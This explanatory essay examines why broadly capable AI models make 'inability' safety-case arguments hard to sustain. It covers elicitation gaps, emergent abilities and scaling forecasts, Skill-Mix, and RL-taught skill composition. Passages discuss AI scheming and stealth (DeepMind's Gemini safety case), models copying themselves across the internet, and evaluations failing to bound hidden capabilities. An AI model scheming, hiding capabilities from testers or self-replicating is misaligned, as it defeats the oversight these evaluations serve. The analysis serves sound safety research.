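# How general capability undermines arguments that an AI system is too weak to be dangerous

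## What an inability argument claims, and why breadth makes it harder

An inability argument is the claim that an AI system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a given harm, however people use or modify it. A spam filter cannot help anyone build a bomb, so its owner needs no safeguard against that. Developers have reasoned in much the same way about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write essays and produce code. If a new model does badly on tasks related to hacking or weapons, the developer concludes that it can release the model. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a note from the British government's AI testing body, says that testers implicitly make this argument whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe.

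An inability argument can form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers already write safety cases, and Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed that developers of the most advanced AI models do the same. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four kinds, using the example of a diamond that a robber might steal. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security firm vouches for its safety (deference). An inability argument is attractive because it does not depend on how the system is guarded. If the argument holds, it would still hold even if the developer published the model's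 parameters, making it an open-weight model that anyone can run and modify.

An inability argument is harder to make for a system with general capability, meaning competence across many kinds of task, including tasks for which nobody specifically trained it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that some developers have warned that their own tests could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models, citing 2025 statements by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. It also says that rigorous assessment is hard because these systems are broad and their abilities depend on context.

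### The standard argument

Clymer and colleagues break the inability argument into six premises. The premises refer to a "red team", a group of people who deliberately attack a system to find its dangers.

1. The red team has identified the strategies by which users, or the model itself, could cause the harm if nothing restricted them.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a model that fails them could not carry out those strategies.
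3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has at the proxy tasks.
5. The model will go on failing them as it learns, or as people modify it, for as long as it is in use.
6. The red team is competitive with users, and with the model, at finding harmful strategies.

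A proxy task is a test task chosen so that failing it is evidence that the model could not carry out the real harm. Testers need proxies because they cannot let a model try to make a bioweapon. In one of Clymer and colleagues' illustrations, the concern is that a terrorist could ask a chatbot for detailed instructions, and the proxy is correctly answering more than half of a set of questions on bioweapon development. In another, the concern is that a model could support itself financially and copy itself across the internet, and the proxy is using a web browser to open an account on an online marketplace for odd jobs. Both proxies are deliberately much easier than the harm itself, so a model that fails the proxy presumably could not cause the harm.

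Testers fine-tune a model because it may fail a task that it could have done. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations is one method of elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance. Testers can also reword the prompt or build a better scaffold (or harness), the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop for acting, so that it can run a program, read the error message and try again. Or they can raise the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write on one attempt. The token budget serves as a measure of computation, and changing it alone can change the score. The elicitation gap is the difference between how a model performed in a test and how the same model performs when better elicited.

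### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Showing that a model has a dangerous ability is easy in principle, because someone only has to get it to succeed. To show that it lacks the ability, testers would have to establish that it fails with every combination of strategy, prompt, tool and token budget that anyone might try. The model's true ability is its best result across all these combinations. Testers try only a small fraction of them, so their best result may understate that ability but cannot overstate it. Testing therefore gives a lower bound on the model's ability, while an inability argument needs an upper bound.

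Ordinary benchmark scores are even further from an upper bound, since they typically average over many attempts. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes that average from what an agent can accomplish with enough resources to work around incidental failures. An agent may stop at a CAPTCHA, at a crashed server or at its own policy of refusing certain requests, and each counts as a failure on a benchmark although none has much to do with the ability being tested. A person intent on harm would solve the CAPTCHA by hand. Benchmarks can also overstate ability because they leave out many of the complications of real tasks, so a model that passes a benchmark may still fail in the world. This is a reason to doubt alarming scores, but it gives little support to an inability argument based on low ones.

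Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability. More thorough testing of the present kind will not change that, they argue, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the limit of what a model can do. They add that a language model can learn a skill from material in its prompt, without further training. If testers find that a model has only some of the skills a dangerous task requires, or that it narrowly fails at all of them, they cannot easily tell whether it would learn the missing skills while doing the task.

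### What a narrow design rules out

For some machines an upper bound costs almost nothing. A chess engine takes in a position and returns a move, and its designers fixed the range of possible outputs before it played its first game. However strong it becomes, and whoever owns it, the worst thing it can return is a very good move. Nobody needs to try a thousand prompts to learn that it will not write a phishing email, since the specification settles the matter. (Someone could replace the engine's insides with a language model, but that would be building a different system.)

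Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, give an example of an inability argument that requires no testing. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, takes in and produces only text, so anyone who knows its architecture and training data can conclude that it cannot process audio. They call the example trivial, and they warn that arguments based on missing affordances become hard to make as systems approach autonomy. An affordance is a means of acting that is available to a system, such as a browser, a payment card or a microphone. A highly autonomous system might obtain affordances that nobody meant to give it. For instance, a text-only model that can run programs could download speech-recognition software, use it to transcribe a recording, and read the transcript.

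Even without autonomy, the design of a language model rules out very little. Its outputs are text, and so are computer programs, laboratory protocols and letters to bank clerks. Any limits must therefore come from what the model learned in training, which no specification lists. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a companion paper, points out that developers do not put in specific capabilities one by one. They find out what a model can do by testing it, and testing sometimes misses capabilities. An inability argument about a general model depends entirely on the six premises, which are unnecessary for the chess engine.

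### Where breadth strains the premises

A general model's ability to combine skills most weakens the premise that a model which fails the proxy task would also fail the real one. A proxy task tends to isolate one skill, because one skill is easy to score, but a general model has many skills and can use them together. The inference is valid only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task, and Barnett and Thiergart note that a single unanticipated route to the same end would invalidate it. Balesni and colleagues propose that evaluators draw a graph of the relevant capabilities and how they depend on one another, then either test every capability on it or show that poor results on the tests they have predict poor results on the tests they lack. Balesni and colleagues concede that there is no agreed way to show that such a graph is complete.

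An emergent ability is one that weaker models lack and stronger models have, and that nobody could have predicted from the weaker models' scores. Researchers dispute how common such abilities are. Where they occur, they undermine the premise that the red team has identified the harmful strategies, since a team that works from what earlier models could do will miss strategies that rely on the new ability. They also weaken the argument that a model will stay incapable. Clymer and colleagues suggest extrapolating from the computation used in training as one way to support that argument, but an extrapolation would miss an ability that appears without warning.

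Elicitation gaps weaken the premise that fine-tuning reliably brings out what a model can do. The demonstrations may teach one way of doing a task when the model would have done better with another, there may be too few demonstrations, or the training may go wrong. Clymer and colleagues consider fine-tuning on demonstrations the best method available, but they say the assumptions behind it are not well understood.

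New scaffolds cast doubt on the premise that the red team is as inventive as the users. Clymer and colleagues expect that a red team will not find the best scaffold for a given task. A red team is a handful of people working for a limited time before release, while any number of outsiders can work on the problem afterwards. A scaffold that someone invents a year later also threatens the premise that the model stays incapable while in use. The developer can watch for such advances and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous, but only while it controls the parameters, so it cannot recall an open-weight model.

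The other remedy that Clymer and colleagues offer is a margin of safety. If a model fails both the proxy task and much easier versions of it, modest gains from a better scaffold or more fine-tuning will probably not matter. GPT-2 has such a margin. Yet they rate the whole approach as weak in its ability to scale to more powerful systems. They reason that a system able to automate half of the cognitive work, by economic value, in one of the world's ten largest economies would likely also be able to do some of the dangerous things, including earning enough to support itself and copying itself across the internet. The broad capability that makes a model commercially valuable therefore reduces its margin of safety. The AI Security Institute accepts a version of this point, that confidence in the inability argument should fall as scores approach the thresholds that mark a system as dangerous.

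### Acceptable risk instead of proof

Inability arguments can be worth making even if testers can never establish an upper bound. This is implicit in the most detailed template for one, *Safety case template for frontier AI*, by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024). Their top-level claim is that deploying a model poses no *unacceptable* cyber risk. They say outright that the template does not guarantee safety and that some of its claims could turn out false. By filling it in, a developer produces an argument whose assumptions other people can see and attack.

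The template works down from that claim to specific tests. Developers first specify risk models, each consisting of an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the model helps someone without technical expertise find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice would. Developers concentrate on the easiest risk models, reasoning that a system that cannot help with a basic attack will not help with a sophisticated one. Next they choose proxy tasks, in this case capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player hacks a target system to retrieve a hidden string. They base the passing score on human performance. Ideally, experiments show how well novices and apprentices do with only internet search, and to pass, the model must not raise novices to the apprentices' level. Finally, the developers run the tests and defend the elicitation.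 For the most capable attackers, this means repeatedly rewriting prompts, adding tools and scaffolds, and fine-tuning until they see no more spurious failures and the returns diminish.

At each step, Goemans and colleagues list "defeaters", which are ways the argument could fail. Evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model does badly. Scores on separate tasks may not show what the model can do when it combines skills. A hostile state may fine-tune the model on a private collection of software vulnerabilities and get better results than the evaluators did. They also assume a few claims without evidence, including that their template covers all the key sources of poor elicitation.

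Goemans and colleagues have the developer argue from inability for known types of attack. For attacks that resemble nothing seen before, they accept that it may not be possible to foresee the risk models or test for them. They propose that the developer instead monitor the world after release, revise the case and, if necessary, take the model offline. This is sensible, but it is no longer an inability argument, which is supposed to hold without any safeguards. For the part of the problem that comes from breadth, the developer is promising to react in time rather than arguing that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

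Buhl and colleagues give a concrete example of a conditional claim in their sketch of a safety case. They define unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least a thousand people. The developer allows in advance for a year's expected gains from scaffolds and prompting, and for gains from additional training that uses over 10% of the computation of the original run. If actual gains exceed this allowance, the safety case no longer applies and the developer has to write a new one. The numbers are only illustrative, and Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical thresholds because they think nobody can yet evaluate them reliably.

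This leaves less disagreement with Barnett and Thiergart than the slogans suggest. They grant that, for misuse by people, evaluators need only do better than the attackers, not find a model's true limit. That is possible in principle if evaluators have advantages such as fine-tuning access or versions of the model without safety training. They lose most of that advantage if the parameters are published or stolen, and a well-funded state may outdo them anyway. When a model pursues harmful ends by itself, evaluators have no human attacker to measure against, and Barnett and Thiergart see no way to justify a claim of inability. Goemans and colleagues confine their template to misuse, the easier case. *Declare and Justify* itself asks developers to publish and defend their assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart want development to halt when that defence is poor, and this is where the dispute lies.

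In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculated how confident a developer must be in each of the seven components of a fragment of the cyber template. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, the developer must be 99.3% confident in every component, which they expect to be very hard to achieve for judgements about future events. The figure assumes that all seven components must hold and that they are independent. A case with several separate arguments for the same claim could support higher overall confidence. By the same calculation, 95% confidence in each of the standard argument's six premises gives about 74% confidence that all six hold, if they are independent.

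Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that severe harm would require both situational awareness, an understanding of the model's own circumstances, and stealth at the level of the best humans, and that the model had failed proxy tasks for these. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the case for its clarity but finds gaps in it. The six reviewers could not tell whether "the model" included scaffolds, long-term memory and tools, so it was unclear which system the argument covered. They also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and in 2012 an erroneous software deployment cost the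 trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Neither involved concealment. The reviewers set the threshold for severe harm at a billion dollars, which is more than Knight Capital lost but less than the estimated $2 billion or more that the CrowdStrike crash cost in Britain alone.

The reviewers' more fundamental concern is how long such a case can last. Situational awareness, and some of the skills that underlie stealth, make an AI product more useful, so the developer is working to create abilities that its safety case depends on the product lacking. They ask the developer to state in the case what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

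## BIG-bench and the dispute over abilities that appear suddenly

Developers want to make inability arguments about future models as well as finished ones. If every model so far has failed at a task and the next will be only somewhat larger, a developer may expect it to fail too. That expectation, like Clymer and colleagues' extrapolation from training computation, assumes that ability grows gradually. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic, Google and elsewhere published evidence that some abilities do not grow this way.

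A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. This loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add data, parameters and computation, so they can estimate a large model's loss before they pay to train it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) showed that scores on a specific task can still jump. The paper compares this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than any one day.

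### Flat scores, then a steep rise

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such jumps, many from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models. They plotted each model's score against its training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic operations a computer performs. On the tasks they call emergent, scores stay near chance over a wide range of computation and then climb steeply.

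One BIG-bench task tests three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then scores rose sharply at about 2×10²² FLOP, in a model with 13 billion parameters. In Google's LaMDA family, scores rose at about 10²³ FLOP and 68 billion parameters. Ganguli and colleagues give figures for three-digit addition alone. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, and the 13-billion model got 8%. The 175-billion model, trained with about 14 times as much computation as the 13-billion model, got 80%.

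MMLU, a set of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects including history, law and mathematics, showed a similar pattern. Models trained with up to about 10²² FLOP did no better on average than guessing (25%), while models trained with 3 to 5×10²³ FLOP did much better. Ganguli and colleagues report that in DeepMind's Gopher family, every model under 6 billion parameters scored below 30% and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. However, Wei and colleagues list no Gopher model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, and the larger of these took about 43 times as much computation to train. The score may have risen gradually between those sizes. Either way, it would have surprised a developer who went straight from the smaller model to the larger one.

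The most instructive case for assessing inability arguments is Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers plausibly suggested that the architecture or training objective might be to blame, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general type as GPT-3, with about eight times as much computation. PaLM beat chance without the proposed change, so more scale was enough to overcome the failure.

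A developer in 2020 who had tested only the smaller GPT-3 models would have seen accuracy on three-digit addition barely improve with size. Extending that trend would have given a confident but wrong forecast for the largest model. The developer could correctly say that the small models were bad at addition, but could not infer that their successor would be too, and so has to test each new model. A limit on training computation would not solve the problem either. Wei and colleagues found 14 BIG-bench tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA models trained with more computation did not. They suggest better data and differences in architecture as possible reasons, though nobody had run the experiments that would separate them.

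### The mirage argument

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had labelled in BIG-bench appeared under one of two scoring rules. Exact string match gives a point only if the whole answer is right, and multiple choice grade does so only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. Under either rule, a model can improve a good deal before it earns a point.

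Suppose a task needs k steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake spoils the result. If mistakes are independent, the model succeeds with probability p^k. For tasks of 10 and 50 steps this gives:

| Chance of getting each step right (p) | Success over 10 steps | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | practically 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.00001 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
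| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

In Schaeffer and colleagues' version, each step is a token, the unit of text that a model produces, such as a digit of a sum. They assume that the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, as (N/c)^α, with constants c and α < 0. The chance of getting one token right is then exp(−(N/c)^α), and the chance of getting k tokens right is about exp(−k(N/c)^α). This formula changes smoothly with N, but when k is large, its graph (with N on a logarithmic scale) stays near zero over a wide range and then climbs steeply. They concede that mistakes are not really independent and claim only that the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

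They tested the idea on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the longer answers by exact match, performance jumped in the familiar way. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the small models scored above chance. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, so a short test can miss a weak ability. Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image-recognition networks, for example by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

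Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that loss improved in small models while the scores stayed near chance, but they could not use the loss to predict where the scores would rise. They also tried BLEU and ROUGE, which give partial credit for overlapping words, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues replied with simulations in which scores on BLEU and a version of ROUGE change sharply when the error rate changes slightly.

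Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reported the result as a reason to "perhaps put that particular concern about AI to bed". But the paper claims only that some of the published emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it says explicitly that it does not claim language models cannot have such abilities.

### When the harm itself is all-or-nothing

The mirage argument explains some jumps, but the jumps can still be dangerous. An exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw, either gives the attacker control of the machine or does not. One bad step can ruin a chemical synthesis. If an attack requires ten steps and a new model raises the chance of success at each step from 80% to 95%, the attacker's overall chance of success goes from 11% to 60%, however smoothly the per-step chance has risen. For harms like these, exact match is a more relevant measure than edit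 distance.

A smooth rise in p, the chance of success on each step, does give testers warning. As p rises from 0.50 to 0.80, success on the whole ten-step task rises only from 0.1% to 11%, so testers who score the steps would see large progress before the final score looked alarming. They could also extend the trend in p to the next model and calculate p^k for it, which is more useful than a series of zeros on the whole task.

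But testers can only score the steps if they know what the steps are. A general model may take a route that nobody has broken into steps, and there are far too many possible combinations of skills to score them all. Wei and colleagues point out that developers had not explicitly included the emergent tasks in training. The same can be true of writing exploits, in which case a developer may have no reason to track p. The steps are also harder to score than in arithmetic. A sum has one right answer, so a tester can count the wrong digits, but a working exploit may share few tokens with the reference solution. Testers would need to define milestones instead, such as finding the flaw and then crashing the program.

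The formula can also underestimate the chance of success. If a model notices and repairs half of its mistakes, a p of 0.80 becomes an effective 0.90, and the chance of completing all ten steps rises from 11% to 35%. Even with an 11% chance per attempt, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 68% chance of succeeding at least once, and can usually tell when an exploit has worked.

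Scoring does not account for every jump, either. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that learned addition from different random seeds, the arbitrary starting points of training. Even under a continuous measure of error, the results fell into two clusters instead of spreading out around an average. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) looked at ten seeds for each size of Pythia, an openly published family of models. At the smaller sizes, some models learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers and others never did, while at 160 and 410 million parameters all ten succeeded. That experiment counted only whether the model's top prediction was right, so it does not by itself refute the mirage argument. It does show that a developer who finds an ability missing from one small model might have found it in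 a model of the same size trained from a different seed.

### How well researchers can predict scores now

Whether the jumps are real would matter less if researchers could reliably forecast "downstream" performance, meaning scores on particular tasks rather than loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to loss. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28 (61%), scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were too noisy to read, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. Only some of these patterns weaken an inability argument. A model getting worse at a dangerous task does not, so 61% is not the rate at which dangerous abilities would take developers by surprise.

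Lourie and colleagues' comparison of two studies is more troubling. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of common sense, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in the other. The studies differed in details such as model architecture, question format and the number of answer choices. A forecast may therefore fail because of a slight change to the test. Lourie and colleagues note that their data come from only two projects and that better methods may overcome the difficulty.

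*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which has the same lead author as the mirage paper, found that changing the metric is not enough to make performance predictable. The study tested five model families on multiple-choice questions. It first measured the log of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it might write. On ARC Challenge, a science test, this correlated with training computation at above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When the study counted only the listed options, the share fell to about 40%. A model can give the correct answer more probability than before and still get the question wrong, because a listed wrong answer has gained even more. The Brier score, a continuous measure that had made LaMDA's jumps disappear in the mirage paper,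 did not restore the lost predictability.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) provide the best case for optimism about predicting benchmark scores. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they carried out 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They kept the ratio of training text to parameters fixed and fitted the formula −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy (adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests), C is training computation, and A and α are positive constants for each benchmark. The formula has the same form as the curve in the mirage argument, with computation in place of parameters. They used runs of up to 6×10²¹ FLOP to predict the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error of about 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points,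 on school mathematics problems.

These are good forecasts, but Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. An inability argument usually concerns a task on which every model so far scores at or near chance, so this method has no usable scores to fit. Their longest forecast also covered a 6.7-fold increase in computation, about half the increase that took GPT-3 from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition.

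*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained on the records of openly published models. Its predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points across 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it worked on model families it had not been trained on. It still bases its predictions on the accuracies a model has already reached. A low average can also include a large error on one task, and if that task is the dangerous one, the error is enough to undermine a safety case.

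Forecasts work best when little changes between models, but developers change a great deal. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss tracks ability across changes in size, architecture and other settings as long as the training data stay fixed. A developer who adds more code or biology papers to the next model's data can no longer rely on that relationship. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training after the main run can also shift task performance substantially while the computation used in the main run stays the same. A forecast based on that computation alone would miss the gain.

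The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that researchers cannot yet tell whether new methods will make emergent abilities easier to forecast, and that they disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are. One newer approach monitors a model's internals during training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 very small language models that differed only in their seeds, and watched for a circuit known to precede the ability to continue a repeated sequence. The circuit appeared a median of 975 training steps before the ability, or about 15% of the run, while an alarm based on loss gave only 50 steps' notice.

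Howe then built an artificial language in which the circuit was useful for another purpose, and trained ten models that could not acquire the ability. The simple alarm went off falsely in all ten. Requiring a second signal, an early improvement in the model's behaviour, removed the false alarms. The work is a single-author preprint about two-layer models, and Howe limits the claim to named abilities whose precursors researchers already know. To get the same warning about exploit-writing, a developer would have to identify the circuits that precede it and monitor them throughout training.

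## Skill-Mix and combinations of skills that nobody tested

Howe's alarms, like most forecasts, concern one named ability at a time. But a dangerous task may require several ordinary abilities used together, such as reading source code and writing a convincing email. A tester who checks each skill separately leaves the combinations untested, and their number grows much faster than the number of skills. A list of 100 skills contains 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three and 75,287,520 sets of five. Testing every set of five would take more than two years at one test per second.

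### The Skill-Mix experiment

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) builds a test around this growth. It uses 101 language skills that have a Wikipedia entry or listing, and so presumably appeared in every model's training data. Examples are metaphor, the red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from the question) and modus ponens (concluding Q from P and "if P then Q"). It also uses 100 topics that are uncommon in writing but not rare, such as duelling. Each trial combines k skills and one topic, drawn at random. The model receives a definition and an example of each skill and must write a text of at most k − 1 sentences that shows all k skills. It may then revise its first answer.

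One Skill-Mix prompt asked for three sentences on duelling that showed self-serving bias, metaphor, statistical syllogism and common-knowledge physics. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, began by calling the duel a "dance with steel" and saying victory was as certain as a dropped object falling, which covered both metaphor and physics. Its answer was one sentence too long, but it corrected this when asked to check. The researchers took more than seven minutes on average to answer a four-skill question.

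A second model grades each text, with one point for each skill and one each for keeping to the topic, making sense and respecting the length limit. Yu and colleagues tried 100 combinations at most values of k. They collected three answers to each and counted the combination as solved if any answer earned full marks. With GPT-4 as grader, the models solved these shares:

| Model | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
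|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, stricter version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 5% | 0% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

The stricter version leaves out the 17 most common skills and gives no credit for a skill that the answer names. Scores also depend heavily on the grader. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat solved 28% of the pairs by GPT-4's grading and 90% by its own. The researchers' spot checks favoured GPT-4's grades.

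Much stronger models have since replaced the ten models that Yu and colleagues tested, so the scores are of historical interest. They still show how poorly ordinary benchmarks measured the ability to combine skills. Falcon-180B-Chat ranked above LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on a popular leaderboard but did worse on Skill-Mix.

### Whether GPT-4 had seen the combinations before

A model could pass by recalling a text that already contained the right mix. To gauge how often this could happen, Yu and colleagues estimated how many of the combinations would appear in a large body of text. If skills occur independently of one another, a given combination of k skills and a topic appears about p_s^k × p_t × L times, where p_s is the average frequency of a skill, p_t is the average frequency of a topic, and L is the number of sentences. They used RedPajama, an open collection of training text, to estimate that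 p_s is at most 0.0144, p_t at most 0.0022 and L at most 5 × 10¹⁰.

For k = 5 this gives at most 0.07, so no more than about 7% of the combinations would appear. GPT-4 solved 12% of them in the stricter version, so at least 5 in 12 of its successes were new combinations. Yu and colleagues claim only that more than a third were. For k = 6 the bound is 0.001 and the success rate was 8%, so nearly all the successes would be new.

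The argument does not show that GPT-4 never relied on memorised examples at k = 5, and it depends on the independence assumption, which the researchers checked only for pairs of skills. Writers may habitually use some skills together, which would make those combinations more common than the formula implies. RedPajama is also a stand-in for GPT-4's own training data, which OpenAI has not published. Still, the margin at k = 6 is wide enough that a fairly large error would not change the conclusion. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model is unable to combine particular skills merely because the training data contains no example of that combination.

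### Why larger models might combine more skills

A few months before Skill-Mix, Arora and Goyal (2023) gave a mathematical reason to expect this in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. They assume that understanding any piece of text requires k skills drawn at random from a very large set, and that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model has understood it. They also assume that a model's errors on these questions track its excess loss, which is the part of its loss not due to the unpredictability of language itself. They rely on earlier experiments showing that excess loss falls smoothly with scale.

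Suppose a model makes mistakes on a fraction θ of the texts. Because each text mixes skills at random, few skills can have error rates well above θ. By the theorem, at least a fraction 1 − α of skills have an error rate of at most βθ, where the permitted values of α and β depend on θ and k.

To extend this to pairs of skills, Arora and Goyal join the texts two by two. Each joined text involves 2k skills, which they treat as k random pairs. If the model erred on 5% of single texts, it errs on at most 10% of joined ones. A larger model with half the excess loss errs on at most 5% of joined texts, so the theorem guarantees it the same competence at pairs that the smaller model had at single skills. Under the scaling law they use, excess loss roughly halves when both parameters and training data grow tenfold. One such increase therefore extends the same competence from single skills to pairs,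 two extend it to sets of four, and three extend it to sets of eight.

In one illustration, a model becomes good at 10,000 individual skills after training on 10¹⁰ tokens. A larger model trained on 10¹³ tokens would then be good at combining most sets of eight of those skills. There are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ such sets, so the training text could have shown only a tiny fraction of them.

Arora and Goyal's guarantee is a lower bound, and real models may do better. However, it covers only answering questions about text like the training text, and it allows for exceptions. They treat specialised subjects such as science and finance as separate clusters of text, and their theory cannot predict how fast a model improves within each one. A developer cannot use it to tell whether the next model will combine, say, virology with laboratory planning. The theory does undermine the default assumption that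 a model hasn't learned a combination of skills if nobody taught it that combination.

### Training models to combine

Arora and Goyal's theory is about how models learn to predict text. Developers have since come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches new skills or only makes existing ones more reliable.

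Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using 25 invented functions that change a string of letters. One removes adjacent repeats and another reverses the string, so the two together turn "balloon" into "nolab". The functions had meaningless names, so the model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, could not guess what they did. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on each function separately. They then trained it, without showing it the definitions, on combinations from one group of functions and tested it on combinations from another.

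After RL on single functions only, the model solved about 90% of single-function problems, but less than 25% of pairs and almost no sets of three. RL on pairs raised accuracy to 64% on pairs, 27% on sets of three and about 15% on sets of four. Rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own correct answers, reached only 15% on the same pairs and never more than 2.6% on sets of three.

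On sets of five, the RL model's lead over the original model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. If RL had only made rare successes more frequent, the original model should have caught up with more attempts. The benefit also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic steps of Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles before RL on the string combinations and 35% after it, with no RL on Countdown. A model that had practised string combinations but never learned those steps failed completely.

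Testers who examined this model after the first stage would have found that it had the individual skills but could hardly ever combine them. Rejection fine-tuning would have changed little, so they could reasonably have concluded that the model was incapable of combining them. Later training on harmless puzzles would then have made that conclusion false. The tasks are artificial, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, but *Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar effect with mathematics problems joined so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. Training on two-part problems raised accuracy on three-part ones from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

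Other experiments found limits to what RL can do. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills separately. The models often exceeded 69% accuracy on each skill, but in almost all cases they failed when a problem needed both. Yuan and colleagues suspect that they failed because the training did not reward combining skills, which fits their own result with single functions. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught versions of a small model to solve arithmetic problems by working forwards, backwards or both. After RL, the versions that knew one method levelled off at about 50% or 60%, while those that knew both reached at least 95%. RL taught the models which method suited which problem, but it did not give them a method they lacked.

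Two papers also disagree about whether RL improves a model's ability to combine skills. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026), a workshop poster, attributes this ability to supervised fine-tuning and reports that RL adds no further depth. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) studied a model whose entire training distribution was known. RL enabled the model to solve new problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

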